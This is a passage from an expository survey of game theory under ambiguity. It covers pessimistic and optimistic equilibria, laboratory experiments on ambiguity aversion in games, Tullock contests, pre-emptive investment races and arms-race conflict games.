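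In a symmetric equilibrium of this model, firms never produce more than the Nash amount, whatever feedback they receive. The outputs a firm considers possible for its rival always include the true one, so a pessimistic firm never underestimates its rival's output. Customers therefore never gain from coarse feedback.

### How much pessimism the results need

Players in a maxmin self-confirming equilibrium consider only the worst case. To test how much depends on this, Koessler and Pahlke let players give some weight to the best case as well. Both cases are limited to behaviour that fits the feedback. The weight on the worst case, which they call α, is γ in the notation used here, and the weight on the best case is λ = 1 − γ.

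In the two-by-two example, the row player still chooses Top if γ is above 0.4. The volunteer's dilemma needs more pessimism. Suppose the four volunteers know that the other six do not volunteer but learn nothing about each other. For each of them, the best case is that the other three volunteer, and her own effort then adds only 1/16. She volunteers if

γ × 1/2 + (1 − γ) × 1/16 ≥ 1/3

which requires a γ of at least 13/21, or about 0.62. Getting six volunteers at a cost of 1/10 requires about 0.77. With the public message, the best case is that all nine others volunteer, which raises the requirement for four volunteers to about 0.67.

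Collusion in the duopoly also depends on the most a rival can produce. If that limit is 9, firms can learn that the rival's output is between 3 and 9. They then collude at γ = 1/2, because the weighted average of 3 and 9 is 6. When γ is below 1/2, no feedback makes them restrict output to the collusive level.

Optimism helps sustain cooperation in games with strategic complements. At γ = 1/2, for example, stag hunters continue to cooperate even if they know from the record only that others hunt stag at least 20% of the time.

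### Steady states, records and organisers

These equilibria are steady states, and some kinds of feedback rule out a steady state. In the two-by-two example, suppose the row player learns how often the column player chooses Left, unless this share is in a range around 40%. In that range, she plays safe and chooses Top. The column player then always chooses Right. Row learns this and switches to Bottom, so Column switches to Left, Row returns to Top, and the cycle continues. Koessler and Pahlke prove that a fully pessimistic equilibrium always exists in games with finitely many actions if the feedback is linear, as when players learn the average of what others do. This guarantee can fail for players who give some weight to the best case.

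A more serious limitation is that players usually must not learn their own payoffs. A firm that produces 3 and earns 18 can work out that its rival also produced 3, since it would have earned only 9 if the rival had produced 6. It would then raise its output to 4.5. Koessler and Pahlke avoid this problem by assuming that each person plays only once and relies on a summary of how many others have played. This assumption could suit a website with many occasional volunteers, but not two firms that compete every year and see their own profits.

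The classic volunteer's dilemma is an exception. The benefit is the same whether one person volunteers or five do, so people can observe their own payoffs for years and still not know whether they are needed.

Players must also not reason too far about each other. A firm that understood Koessler and Pahlke's theory could predict that its rival would produce 3, even if the published range was 0 to 6. Koessler and Pahlke mention a related theory by Lipnowski and Sadler that narrows players' beliefs by requiring others' behaviour to make sense. In the duopoly, narrowing beliefs this way would undermine the collusion.

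The organiser has the full record, while players see only a summary and know how it relates to the record. An organiser who wants more contributions benefits from hiding how much others already give. In practice, people who suspected this might look for other information or stop trusting the summary.

### Games played only once

Someone who plays a game only once may still know how others have played it, as Koessler and Pahlke's players do. If nobody has played anything similar, every strategy available to the other players is consistent with the evidence. A fully pessimistic player then chooses a maximin strategy. A less pessimistic player has to form an estimate and decide how much to trust it, so the weight γ is again a matter of judgement.

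The objection that players learn does not apply in such a case, but players also have less reason to expect their best estimates to be right. In equilibrium under ambiguity, players expect each other to play only best responses. Without a record of past play, they can form such expectations only by reasoning about the game or by talking beforehand.

Pessimism affects a player's own choice in the same way whether or not her estimate of what the other will do is correct. In the earlier public good game between two neighbours, a player with γ = 0.5 who expects the other to give 6 will give 4.5 herself, compared with 3 if she had no doubts. But how much she gives also depends on her estimate, which neither experience nor the equilibrium condition has corrected.

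## What laboratory experiments have found

In most experiments on ambiguity about opponents, strangers play a game once, or play several games without seeing the results, so they cannot learn from experience how others play. Most of these games include a safe option that pays the same whatever the other player does. A sufficiently pessimistic player chooses this option, while a player with Nash equilibrium beliefs usually does not. People can also choose it for reasons unrelated to ambiguity, and the experiments differ in how well they rule these out.

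### A direct test with substitutes and complements

Kelsey and le Roux directly tested Eichberger and Kelsey's 2002 theorem with 181 students in Delhi and Exeter, who played two games with strategic complements and two with strategic substitutes. Each player had three options in each game, and nobody learned what an opponent had done until the end. In three of the games, the only Nash equilibrium without randomising was for both players to choose their middle option. The fourth game, which had strategic substitutes, had three such equilibria.

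On average, 69% of row players chose the safe option in the games with complements. In the games with substitutes, 54% chose it when there were several Nash equilibria and 65% when there was one. In those two games, column players chose their safe option 74% and 63% of the time, respectively. In the games with complements, the column players' safe option was also their Nash strategy, so their choices do not show which of the two theories explains their behavior. Few row players followed Nash equilibrium in these games, and only 13% and 17% of those facing opponents from their own country chose the middle option.

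Kelsey and le Roux conclude that ambiguity had opposite effects in the two kinds of game, as the theorem predicts. Their results are good evidence that people prefer safe options, but weaker evidence about substitutes and complements. In all four games, the theory predicts that ambiguity will lead row players to choose their lowest action, which is also the safe one. Anyone who simply liked a guaranteed payoff would make the same choices. The games with substitutes also differ from the worked examples in which pessimism helps both players, because both players earn less when they play safe than when they both choose the middle option.

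### Best-shot and weakest-link games

A stronger test needs a safe option that is a high action in one game and a low action in another. *Dragon Slaying with Ambiguity* (le Roux and Kelsey, 2015) compares two public-good games with this property. In a best-shot game, only the largest contribution counts. For example, when a dragon besieges a village, one knight takes the risk of killing it and everyone benefits. In a weakest-link game, only the smallest contribution counts. For example, when each islander maintains one section of a sea wall, the water comes in where the wall is lowest. With two players, the weakest-link game is the one described earlier, in which each player receives the lower of the two efforts minus the cost of their own effort.

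Students chose an effort of 100, 110, 120, 130, 140 or 150, and each unit cost them half a unit. The table gives a player's payoff for the two extreme efforts:

| Own effort | Other gives 100 | Other gives 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Best shot, 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Best shot, 150 | 75 | 75 |
| Weakest link, 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Weakest link, 150 | 25 | 75 |

Efforts are strategic substitutes in the best-shot game, because a player does best to give 150 if the other gives 100, and 100 if the other gives 150. In the weakest-link game they are complements, because a player does best to match the other's effort. The safe choice is 150 in the best-shot game and 100 in the weakest-link game.

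Suppose a player with no optimism expects the other to give 150. In the best-shot game, giving 100 is worth 100(1 − γ) + 50γ = 100 − 50γ, compared with 75 for giving 150. In the weakest-link game, giving 150 is worth 75 − 50γ, compared with 50 for giving 100. Once γ exceeds 1/2, the safe choice is better in both games, and the only equilibrium is for both players to give 150 in the best-shot game and 100 in the weakest-link game.

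Some students faced only opponents from their own country, some faced only Indian opponents, and some made separate choices against each:

| Opponent | Weakest link: gave 100 | Weakest link: gave 100–120 | Best shot: gave 150 | Best shot: gave 130–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local only (60 students) | 22% | 65% | 47% | 67% |
| Indian only (61 students) | 8% | 59% | 43% | 59% |
| Both (60 students): local | 27% | 58% | 40% | 55% |
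| Both (60 students): Indian | 28% | 53% | 43% | 57% |

Both sets of choices lean only moderately in the direction the theorem predicts, since someone choosing at random would give 100–120 half the time and 130–150 half the time. Students who faced only local opponents gave an average of 132 in the best-shot game, compared with 125 in its Nash equilibria, and an average of 122 in the weakest-link game. In the weakest-link game, any effort level is a Nash equilibrium if all players choose it, so the average contribution was below the best equilibrium but not below all of them. The most common choice was 120. A strong pessimist would give 100, so the theory can explain 120 only if players had milder doubts and expected 120 from each other.

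In 84 of the 241 pairs of choices, a student combined low effort in the weakest-link game with high effort in the best-shot game, as a pessimist would. The opposite combination, which suggests optimism, occurred 42 times. The difference is statistically significant, but caution in one game barely predicted caution in the other. Students chose high effort in the best-shot game in 60% of the pairs with low effort in the weakest-link game and in 58% of the pairs with high effort in that game.

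In Kelsey and le Roux's four games, by contrast, students who chose the safe option in one game tended to choose it in the others, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.80. The two papers report the same numbers of men and women, in the same places and months, so the papers probably describe the same students and should not count as two independent confirmations of the theory.

An experiment by Harrison and Hirshleifer in 1989 provides contrary evidence. According to le Roux and Kelsey, it found that free-riding was worse than usual in best-shot games and milder in weakest-link games. The participants played repeatedly, and le Roux and Kelsey suggest that playing only once creates more ambiguity. This is plausible, because someone who plays a best-shot game repeatedly can learn whether the other player will contribute.

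### Foreign opponents, a granny and a game theorist

Kelsey and le Roux expected the Exeter students to find Indian opponents harder to predict and so to play more safely against them. The results were inconsistent. In the two games with complements, 83% and 87% of row players facing Indian opponents chose the safe option, compared with 63% and 73% of those facing local ones. There was no such difference in the games with substitutes. Students who chose separately for each kind of opponent played safe less often against the Indian one in three of the four games. In the weakest-link game, students who faced only Indian opponents were less likely to give 100.

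Nationality may be a poor way to create ambiguity between university students. Students who faced both opponents may also have wanted to appear consistent. In addition, the Indian students had already made their choices, and the Exeter students knew that they could not affect those students' earnings. Any difference could therefore reflect concern for the other player instead of doubt about what that player would do.

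Eichberger, Kelsey and Schipper (2006), in *Granny versus Game Theorist*, chose opponents who differed more. One was an 84-year-old grandmother from a village in Saxony who had had trouble understanding the experiment, and the other was a professor of economic theory. Both were real people who had made their choices in advance. Of the 54 participants in Bonn, 18 played against both, 18 against the grandmother alone and 18 against each other.

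Participants who faced both opponents clearly found the grandmother less predictable. On a scale from 0 to 5, they rated their certainty about her behaviour at 1.6 on average and their certainty about the professor's at 3.3. They also played more cautiously against her:

| Type of game | Cautious choice against the grandmother | Cautious choice against the professor | Significance level |
|---|---|---|---|
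| Complements | 36% | 21% | 0.11 |
| Substitutes | 28% | 18% | 0.10 |
| Complements with several equilibria | 55% | 33% | 0.08 |

All three differences have the predicted sign, but none is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level, as one might expect with only 18 people. Participants who played only against the grandmother were no more cautious than those who played against fellow students, but they were more cautious than those who played against both her and the professor. In urn experiments, by contrast, people are usually more averse to ambiguity when they compare two bets side by side.

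Eichberger and colleagues also varied the payoffs. In the simplest game, the safe option pays 25, while the Nash option pays 100 unless the opponent makes one particular choice, in which case it pays nothing. Someone who does not expect that choice plays safe only if γ is above about 3/4. In later versions the safe payment rises to 97, and a γ of about 0.03 is enough to make that person play safe. As the theory predicts, more participants played safe as the safe payment rose, although the change was not significant when the opponent was the professor. Risk aversion, or a belief that the opponent might make the bad choice with some small ordinary probability, would have the same effect.

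Pulford and Colman (2007), in *Ambiguous games: Evidence for strategic ambiguity aversion*, let 195 participants choose between two kinds of opponent. One was indifferent between the available strategies, which gave known odds. The other could be any of several types, each with a different dominant strategy. Most participants preferred the known odds. Half the participants knew that the types were equally likely, which made the odds the same in both games. When participants had to wait a week for the result, those who knew this had a significantly weaker preference for the opponent with known odds. The experiment shows that people avoid ambiguous opponents when they can, but it does not show how they play when they have to face one.

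### Altruism

In a public goods game, people may contribute more than the Nash amount because they care about the other players. Di Mauro and Finocchiaro Castro (2011), in *Kindness, confusion, or … ambiguity?*, removed this motive by pairing each person with a computer program that gained nothing from their contributions. Some participants knew the probabilities of the program's choices, while others had only vague information about them. Comparing the two groups separates ambiguity from risk, because both faced risk.

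*An Experimental Study on the Effect of Ambiguity in a Coordination Game* (Kelsey and le Roux, 2014) reports that contributions were significantly higher with vague probabilities, as the theory predicts for strategic substitutes. However, Di Mauro and Finocchiaro Castro note that the participants' apparent attitude to ambiguity depended on where the Nash total lay within the range of possible contributions, although a fixed attitude should not depend on this. Mistakes could produce this pattern, because they mostly raise contributions when the Nash amount is near zero and lower them when it is near the maximum. But mistakes could explain the difference between the two groups only if they were more common when the probabilities were vague.

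A drawback of removing altruism in this way is that a program with vague probabilities is more like Ellsberg's urn than like a person, since participants cannot predict its choices by thinking about motives.

Altruism is less of a problem in the experiment with the grandmother, because Eichberger and colleagues' preliminary check suggests that concern for the other player or for equal payoffs would have discouraged the cautious choices they observed.

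### Limited reasoning

Safe play may also come from people who expect others not to think very far ahead. Kelsey and le Roux's coordination experiment shows how hard this is to distinguish from pessimism. Eighty students in Delhi and Exeter played this game, in which x is a safe payment to the column player:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0 | 300, 100 | 50, x |
| **Bottom** | 100, 300 | 0, 0 | 55, x |

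When x is between 100 and 300, Right always pays the column player more than Middle. A row player who realises that the column player will therefore not choose Middle chooses Bottom, which pays more than Top against either remaining strategy. A column player who foresees that chooses Left and gets 300, so Right is not part of any Nash equilibrium. Yet 73% of column players chose Right when x was 120, and 98% did when x was 260.

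Pessimism could explain this, but only the result at x = 120 requires some aversion to risk or ambiguity. A column player who expects Bottom but has doubts values Left at 300(1 − γ), so Right is at least as good if γ is 0.6 or more at x = 120, and 0.13 or more at x = 260. Row players actually chose Top and Bottom about equally often, so Left earned only about 150 on average. A column player who correctly guessed these odds would choose Right for any x of 170 or more, even without an aversion to risk or ambiguity. At x = 120, however, most column players chose Right even though Left was worth about 150.

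Kelsey and le Roux acknowledge that a theory of limited reasoning could explain why players often chose Right. They object that such theories let a researcher freely adjust players' levels of reasoning to fit the data, but the same objection applies to γ when nobody has measured it separately.

They also describe a helpful control that Kelsey and le Roux did not run. Column players would face a computer that chose Top and Bottom as often as real row players did, and would know these odds. If a player switched from Right to Left in this version, their original choice of Right would have been a reaction to ambiguity or to playing against a person, not to risk.

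### Risk aversion

Kelsey and le Roux do not measure risk aversion in their three papers, although a risk-averse player, like an ambiguity-averse one, favors a payment that never varies. They argue that risk aversion should matter little when stakes are small, but later evidence makes this doubtful. In an experiment that Calford (2017) reports in *Uncertainty Aversion in Game Theory*, about a third of the participants in his main analysis preferred a certain $15 to an even chance of $25 or $10, which is worth $17.50 on average.

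Differences between men and women also suggest that risk aversion plays a part. In both of Kelsey and le Roux's experiments, women were more likely than men to choose the safe option in games, but they were no more likely to choose the unambiguous bet in urn problems. In Calford's experiment, women were more risk-averse than men.

Calford set out to separate the two attitudes. His participants, 206 of them in the main part, first chose between bets on an urn with five red and five yellow balls and an urn with an unknown mixture. Another choice, between bets with known odds, measured their risk aversion. They then played this game for Canadian dollars:

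| Row player's choice | Row player's payoff if the column player chooses X | Row player's payoff if the column player chooses Y | Column player's payoff from X | Column player's payoff from Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 25 | 14 | 20 | 12 |
| **B** | 14 | 25 | 20 | 12 |
| **C** | 18 | 18 | 12 | 22 |

Whatever probability the row player gives to X, either A or B has an expected payoff of at least 19.5. C pays a certain 18, so a row player averse to neither risk nor ambiguity never chooses it. If the column player knows this, X is better than Y, and the row player should then choose A. A risk-averse or ambiguity-averse row player may still prefer C. For example, a row player who expects X but has doubts prefers C to A when γ is above 7/11, or about 0.64.

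Calford excluded people whose risk attitude was unclear or who had made any mistake on the comprehension questions, which left 116. The next table shows how many of them chose A:

| | Not averse to ambiguity | Averse to ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| **Low risk aversion** | 74% | 58% |
| **High risk aversion** | 61% | 41% |

Risk aversion and ambiguity aversion each lower the share who chose A by a similar amount. Only the group with both aversions differs significantly from the group in the top left. People with high risk aversion were also more likely to be averse to ambiguity (55%, compared with 25% of the others). If an experiment measures only one aversion, its estimate of that aversion's effect therefore includes part of the other's. In Calford's data, ignoring ambiguity aversion makes the effect of risk aversion look about one and a half times as large as it is.

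Calford also tested whether people expect caution from others. New participants took the column player's role against someone from the main part and saw that person's earlier bets. Everyone whose opponent had shown neither aversion chose X, compared with 30% of those whose opponent had shown both. Among other participants, who saw only the opponent's urn choice, 96% chose X against someone who was not averse to ambiguity and 67% against someone who was. One person's pessimism can therefore change what a less pessimistic opponent does, as the theory assumes.

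Ivanov (2011), in *Attitudes to ambiguity in one-shot normal-form games*, instead inferred people's attitudes from how they played. In his main treatment, he classified 32% of participants as ambiguity-loving, 46% as neutral and only 22% as averse. To separate ambiguity from risk, he relied on what participants said they expected their opponents to do, but Calford points out that participants had no financial reason to answer carefully. Calford's own method avoids this weakness but cannot distinguish ambiguity-loving people from neutral ones.

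Calford classified 35% of his participants as averse to ambiguity. If his figure and Ivanov's are roughly right, ambiguity aversion is too rare to explain why more than half the players chose the safe option in each of Kelsey and le Roux's games. Risk aversion, limited reasoning or a simple liking for certainty must account for many of those choices, unless the players found those games far more ambiguous.

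### Confusion and methods of payment

Confused participants may choose a safe option because they find it easiest to understand. Eichberger and colleagues found some evidence of confusion in the games with complements and a single equilibrium, where 44% of choices against the professor were of a third option that neither Nash equilibrium nor their theory predicts. Calford's comprehension questions are the most careful attempt to address confusion. Even so, 26% of the people in his strictest group, who understood the payoffs and showed neither aversion, did not choose A. He suggests that some people see ambiguity in other people's behaviour but not in the contents of an urn. These participants may instead have doubted whether the column player would follow the reasoning.

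The way researchers pay participants can hide ambiguity aversion. Experimenters often ask for several decisions and then pay for one chosen at random. *Randomize at your own Risk* warns that this makes attitudes to ambiguity hard to observe, because people may treat all their decisions as one large gamble. If they do, betting on black in one round and yellow in another is a hedge, like the coin toss in Raiffa's argument, and an ambiguity-averse person may look indifferent to ambiguity. Kelsey and le Roux paid for one randomly chosen game and one urn problem. Calford reduced the problem by fixing the paid game at the start of each session and revealing it only at the end.

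### The Goeree and Holt anomalies

In 2001, Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt published a set of games in which people behave as Nash equilibrium predicts until the researchers change a payoff that should make no difference. In one, a weakest-link game with efforts from 110 to 170, the Nash equilibria are the same whether a unit of effort costs 0.1 or 0.9. Le Roux and Kelsey report that people nevertheless chose high efforts at the low cost, and that most chose low efforts at the high cost.

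In *Are the Treasures of Game Theory Ambiguous?*, Eichberger and Kelsey argue that ambiguity explains this change. As shown earlier, if c is the cost of a unit of effort, only the highest effort is an equilibrium when λ > c, and only the lowest is when γ > 1 − c. Players with γ = λ = 0.2 meet the first condition at a cost of 0.1 and the second at a cost of 0.9, so the same moderate doubts can produce both results. At a cost of 0.5 they meet neither condition, and every common effort level remains an equilibrium. This fits the wide spread of choices in le Roux and Kelsey's weakest-link game, where the cost was 0.5.

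However, ordinary probabilities can explain the results too. Suppose a player spreads her probabilities over the whole range of efforts the other player might choose. She expects to gain from another unit of effort as long as the chance that the other gives more is greater than the cost, c. At a cost of 0.1, she stops near the top of the range, where that chance has fallen to 10%, and at a cost of 0.9 she stops near the bottom. The anomaly is strong evidence that people do not have the exact beliefs that Nash equilibrium requires, but it does not show that their beliefs are ambiguous.

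### The direction and size of the effect

The clearest estimates of how much ambiguity affects play come from experiments that compare different opponents or people with different attitudes. Participants were between 10 and 22 percentage points more likely to play safe against the grandmother than against the professor. In Calford's game, people who were averse to ambiguity were 16 to 20 points less likely to choose A than others with similar risk aversion. These estimates come from small groups and are imprecise. Rates of safe play were much higher in Kelsey and le Roux's games, but those experiments had no version with known odds, so the rates do not measure the effect of ambiguity.

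Experiments support the claim that pessimism reduces cooperation under strategic complements more consistently than the claim that it increases cooperation under strategic substitutes. Low efforts in weakest-link games and caution towards the grandmother fit the theory for complements. Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2020) also cite an earlier experiment in which ambiguity aversion reduced trust in a trust game, where one person hands over money that the other can share or keep.

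In games with strategic substitutes, contributions in the best-shot game were above the Nash average, but results in the experiment with a computer partner depended on where the Nash total lay. The optimism that Bruttel and colleagues found in a market-entry game would reduce cooperation. In Brañas-Garza and colleagues' large experiment, ambiguity about a threshold had no measurable effect on average contributions.

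### Whether attitudes to urns predict play against people

A stricter test of the theory would be to measure a person's attitude to ambiguity with an urn and then predict how that person will play. Kelsey and le Roux tried this in both of their experiments by alternating games with bets on a version of Ellsberg's single urn. The correlation between choosing the safe strategy and choosing the unambiguous colour was close to zero in the coordination experiment and weakly negative in the experiment on substitutes and complements.

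They conclude that people tend to like ambiguity in urns and dislike it in games, but the urn results do not support the first claim well. When all bets paid 100, 73% of the 181 students chose the ball with known odds, which is the usual aversion to ambiguity. When that ball paid 95, only 26% still chose it. Most students were therefore unwilling to give up even 5% of the prize to avoid ambiguity, but this does not show that they liked it. The 27% who chose an unknown ball even when the known one paid 105 are better evidence, though some of them may have been confused.

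Kelsey and le Roux plausibly suggest that games might seem more ambiguous than urns because people can start by treating an urn's unknown colours as equally likely, but have no such obvious starting point for an opponent's choices. A person could then have the same attitude, γ/(γ + λ), in both settings but perceive different amounts of ambiguity, γ + λ. A weak correlation between behaviour in the two settings therefore does not by itself show that attitudes change.

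Calford found a closer connection. In his experiment, 71% of people who were not averse to ambiguity in the urn task chose A, compared with 49% of those who were, though part of this gap reflects risk aversion. He presented the urn bets as a game and excluded people who had misunderstood the payoffs, which may have strengthened the link. Even so, many people's choices differed between the two tasks.

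This weakens one answer to the complaint that equilibrium under ambiguity can explain too much. That answer was to take γ and λ from another source, but a person's choices about an urn seem to be a poor guide to what they will do in a game. Measurements from similar games might work better, though the same students could still be cautious in a weakest-link game and not in a best-shot game.

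## Contests, arms races and races to be first

A competitor who falls slightly behind in a race may try harder, while one who falls far behind may give up. More effort by one side can therefore raise or lower the other's, which is why many races are games of neither strategic substitutes nor strategic complements. The effect of ambiguity then depends on who is ahead and which extremes the players have in mind.

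### Two equal contestants

Economists often represent such rivalry by a Tullock contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock. It works like a lottery in which players buy tickets for a single prize and nobody gets their money back. Lawsuits, election campaigns and patent races have a similar structure. Suppose that two players value the prize at V. A player who spends x while the other spends y wins with probability x/(x + y), so her expected payoff is

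u = V·x/(x + y) − x

Suppose a player spends x and her rival spends y to compete for a prize worth V, and her chance of winning is x/(x + y). One more unit of spending raises her expected prize by Vy/(x + y)². She should spend until this gain falls to 1, the cost of the unit, so her best response is √(Vy) − y. This rises with y until y = V/4 and then falls. With V = 100, the best response is 16 to a rival who spends 4, 25 to one who spends 25, 16 to one who spends 64, and nothing to one who spends 100. In the Nash equilibrium, both players spend 25, and each has an expected payoff of 25.

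Now suppose that each player can spend anything from 0 to 100 and that both face ambiguity. For a player who spends 25, another unit is worth 1 if her rival also spends 25. It is worth only 0.64 if the rival spends 100, because she will probably lose anyway, and 0 if the rival spends nothing, because she has already won. Extra spending therefore looks less worthwhile to her if she doubts that her rival will spend 25, whether she fears the rival will spend more or thinks the rival may spend less.

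In a symmetric equilibrium with γ = 0.3 and λ = 0, the spending level x satisfies

0.7 × 100/(4x) + 0.3 × 100²/(x + 100)² = 1

which gives about 21.9. With λ = 0.3 and γ = 0, the second term disappears and both players spend 17.5. Optimism has the larger effect because an unopposed player gains nothing at all from extra spending. Each player's expected payoff rises from 25 to 28.1 with pessimism and to 32.5 with optimism, since less money goes into a contest that each still wins half the time.

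*Contests with Ambiguity* (Kelsey and Melkonyan, 2018) shows that whenever two players value the prize equally, any ambiguity lowers both players' spending below the Nash level. Extra spending is most valuable when the contest is even. If the prize is worth V and a player spends x, another unit of spending is worth at most V/(4x), whatever the rival does, so no belief about the rival can justify spending more than V/4, the Nash level.

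If only one player has doubts, both still spend less, but the doubtful player cuts back more. For example, if Ann has γ = 0.3 and Ben has no doubts, Ann spends about 21.8 and Ben 24.9. Ben hardly reacts because his best response is almost flat near its peak. He wins 53% of the time, and his expected payoff rises to 28.4, while Ann's stays close to 25.

### Stronger and weaker contestants

When one player spends more than the other, the cross-partial derivative shows how each would react to a change by the rival. For the player who spends x, it is

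∂²u/∂x∂y = V(x − y)/(x + y)³

An increase in the rival's effort raises the marginal return to effort for the player who spends more and lowers it for the one who spends less. Near equilibrium, the stronger player's effort is therefore a strategic complement, since she spends more to stay ahead when her rival does. The weaker player's effort is a strategic substitute, since he spends less when she spends more.

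Suppose that the prize is worth 100 to Ann but only 25 to Ben. Without ambiguity Ann spends 16 and Ben 4, so Ann wins 80% of the time. The next table shows what happens when one of them has doubts, with a weight of 0.3 on the extreme case:

| Who has doubts | Extreme case | Ann spends | Ben spends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 16 | 4 |
| Ann, pessimistic | Ben spends 30 | 17.0 | 3.6 |
| Ann, pessimistic | Ben spends 100 | 15.3 | 4.2 |
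| Ben, pessimistic | Ann spends 100 | 13.3 | 2.5 |
| Ben, optimistic | Ann spends 4 | 17.2 | 4.9 |

A pessimistic leader may spend more or less than before. If Ann fears that Ben might spend 30, she sees a close race and spends more, but if she fears that he might spend 100, she sees a race she would probably lose and spends less. The turning point is 64, the other level of Ben's spending to which her best response is 16. The effect of fear on a leader therefore depends on both how bad the worst case is and how much weight she gives it.

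A pessimistic laggard spends less, so the leader can spend less too, and in this example both have higher expected payoffs. Optimism can make a laggard spend more, because he hopes the race is closer than it is. The leader then spends more to stay ahead. But if Ben thought Ann might spend almost nothing, his best case would be an easy win, and he would have little reason to spend more.

Kelsey and Melkonyan state that if both players perceive some ambiguity, neither spends more than the stronger player's Nash amount. This is true when the prizes are equal, but the example contradicts it when they are not. Ann spends more than 16 in two of the cases, and the numbers would barely change if the other player perceived a tiny amount of ambiguity too.

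### Contests with many players

With three or more equal players, each spends less than the others combined. In a five-player contest for a prize of 100, everyone spends 16 in the Nash equilibrium, so each faces a total of 64 from the other four. If a player imagines that the others might spend only 4 each, their total falls to 16, which equals her own spending. Another unit of spending is then worth 1.56 to her instead of 1. Optimism can therefore push spending above the Nash level, which is impossible with two equal players.

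Kelsey and Melkonyan find that players overspend only if they are optimistic enough and the number of contestants is neither very small nor very large. In one of their examples, the prize is worth 100 and each player thinks the others will spend between 5 and 100. When players put 10% of their total weight for ambiguity on the worst case (γ/(γ + λ) = 0.1), they overspend if there are between 4 and 16 players. At 40%, they overspend only if there are between 5 and 9. In very large contests, even an optimist's spending is far below the others' total.

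In most laboratory contests, people spend much more than Nash equilibrium predicts, sometimes so much that they lose money on average, and they differ widely in how much they spend. Kelsey and Melkonyan suggest that optimism could explain the overspending and a mixture of optimists and pessimists could explain the variation. Optimism cannot explain overspending in contests between two equal players, because no belief can make someone who cares only about money spend more than V/4. Other explanations, such as that people enjoy winning or make mistakes, can apply to contests of any size.

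Kelsey and Melkonyan find some support for their two-player result in an experiment by Godoy and colleagues. Participants spent less when they chose simultaneously than when one chose first and the other could see the choice. Standard theory predicts that equal players will spend the same in both versions, because the first mover also does best to spend V/4. Doubts about the other player could explain the gap, since they matter less when spending is visible.

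Ambiguity about the prize also seems to discourage effort. Deck, Hathaway and colleagues (2025) report in *Contests with Ambiguous Prizes* that participants invested significantly less when the prize's value was ambiguous than when it was risky.

### Racing to invest first

In other races, the players choose when to act instead of how much to spend. Suppose Ann's and Ben's firms can each make an irreversible investment in a growing market. Waiting is worthwhile because the market may become more profitable, but the first to invest earns monopoly profits until the other follows. If Ann's firm plans to invest next year, Ben's firm gains by investing slightly sooner, which gives Ann's firm a reason to invest sooner still. The planned dates keep moving earlier until investing first is worth no more than investing second. According to *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty* (Steg, 2015), such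 pre-emption destroys value.

Hellmann and Thijssen (2016), in *Fear of the Market or Fear of the Competitor?*, add ambiguity to this kind of race. Each firm's income is proportional to the size of the market, which grows at some average rate with random shocks. An ambiguity-averse firm knows only that the average growth rate lies within a range, and it judges each plan by the worst rate for that plan.

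For a firm that invests second, the worst case is always the lowest growth rate, because its only risk comes from the market. Hellmann and Thijssen call this "fear of the market". A firm that invests first also faces the risk that its rival will follow once the market is large enough, which would happen sooner with faster growth. This "fear of the competitor" can make the highest growth rate the worst case.

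Which fear dominates depends on how much of its income the leader loses when the rival follows. The lowest growth rate is always the worst case if that share is at most 1/β, where β is the positive solution of

½σ²β(β − 1) + mβ − r = 0

Here σ is the size of the random shocks, m is the lowest possible growth rate and r is the interest rate at which firms discount future income. If the leader would lose a larger share of its income than this limit, it fears slow growth while the market is small and fast growth once the rival is close to entering. In Hellmann and Thijssen's main numerical example, the leader would lose 44% of its income when the rival enters. The limit is about 16% when the growth rate could be anywhere from −1% to 9%, so both fears matter.

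In this model, a firm's fear of its competitor is a fear that any lead will be short, which makes being first less attractive. These doubts raise the market size at which the firm wants to invest, and in the numerical examples they also make it less willing to pre-empt its rival. If neither firm in the main example has doubts, the threat of pre-emption makes one of them invest when the market reaches a size of about 4.3, although a firm safe from pre-emption would wait until 6.2. As one firm becomes more doubtful, its confident rival can wait longer without losing the lead. Eventually the threat disappears and the confident firm invests at 6.2.

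Doubts can also reverse the order of investment. Without ambiguity, the firm with the lower cost always invests first. With the same range of growth rates, a firm with doubts invests first only if its rival's costs are at least about 35% higher.

An exception to the delay arises when both firms have doubts and the less doubtful firm becomes slightly more doubtful. That firm would then be slower to follow if the other led, so leading is worth more to the other firm. The less doubtful firm therefore has to invest slightly sooner to stay ahead. Whalley and Zhang find a similar effect of optimism about growth in *The Impact of Optimism on the Order and Timing of Entry* (2019). In their model, an optimistic firm enters before an otherwise identical rival, but in a larger market than if neither firm were optimistic.

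Hellmann and Thijssen allow ambiguity about the market but not about the rival's strategy. Their firms know how large the market must be before the rival invests, though not when it will reach that size. A simple example shows why doubts about the rival's strategy could hasten investment. The table gives one firm's payoffs:

| | Rival waits | Rival invests now |
|---|---|---|
| **Invest now** | 6 | 4 |
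| **Wait** | 8 | 1 |

If each firm is confident that the other will wait, both wait. With λ = 0, a doubtful firm that expects its rival to wait values waiting at 8 − 7γ and investing at 6 − 2γ, so it invests immediately if γ exceeds 0.4. Early investment is a strategic complement here and harms the other firm, so pessimism reduces cooperation, as it does in the stag hunt.

Firms tend to invest later when the income from investing is ambiguous, and sooner when the ambiguity is about whether a rival will move first. Ambiguity can also lead a single firm to invest sooner if investing resolves the ambiguity at once, because the firm then faces it only while waiting. Mason and Weeds (2005) show that ordinary risk can also speed up a race. When each firm benefits from the other's investment as well as its own, more risk can raise the value of leading by more than the value of following, so that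 the leader invests sooner.

### Fear and deterrence in arms races

Some arms races are close to pure games of complements or substitutes. Baliga and Sjöström (2009), in *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty*, represent both with one set of payoffs. Each country chooses to be hawkish, for example by building weapons or sending troops, or to be dovish. Its own payoffs are:

| | Rival is hawkish | Rival is dovish |
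|---|---|---|
| **Hawkish** | h − c | h |
| **Dovish** | −d | 0 |

The number h measures a country's hostility, which only that country knows. Facing a hawkish rival costs c to a country that is hawkish itself and d to one that is not. If the rival is hawkish with probability p, being hawkish is better than being dovish by

h + (d − c)p

If d is larger than c, hawkishness is a strategic complement, because a country that expects aggression has more reason to arm. If c is larger, hawkishness is a strategic substitute, because a clash between two hawks is so damaging that each would rather back down.

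Uncertainty about hostility has opposite effects in the two cases. With complements, countries that would prefer peace arm because their rival might be a committed hawk. This frightens countries that are more peaceful still, and the fear spreads. With substitutes, less hostile countries back down because they might meet a committed hawk, which Baliga and Sjöström call "deterrence by fear". Their more hostile rivals then become bolder.

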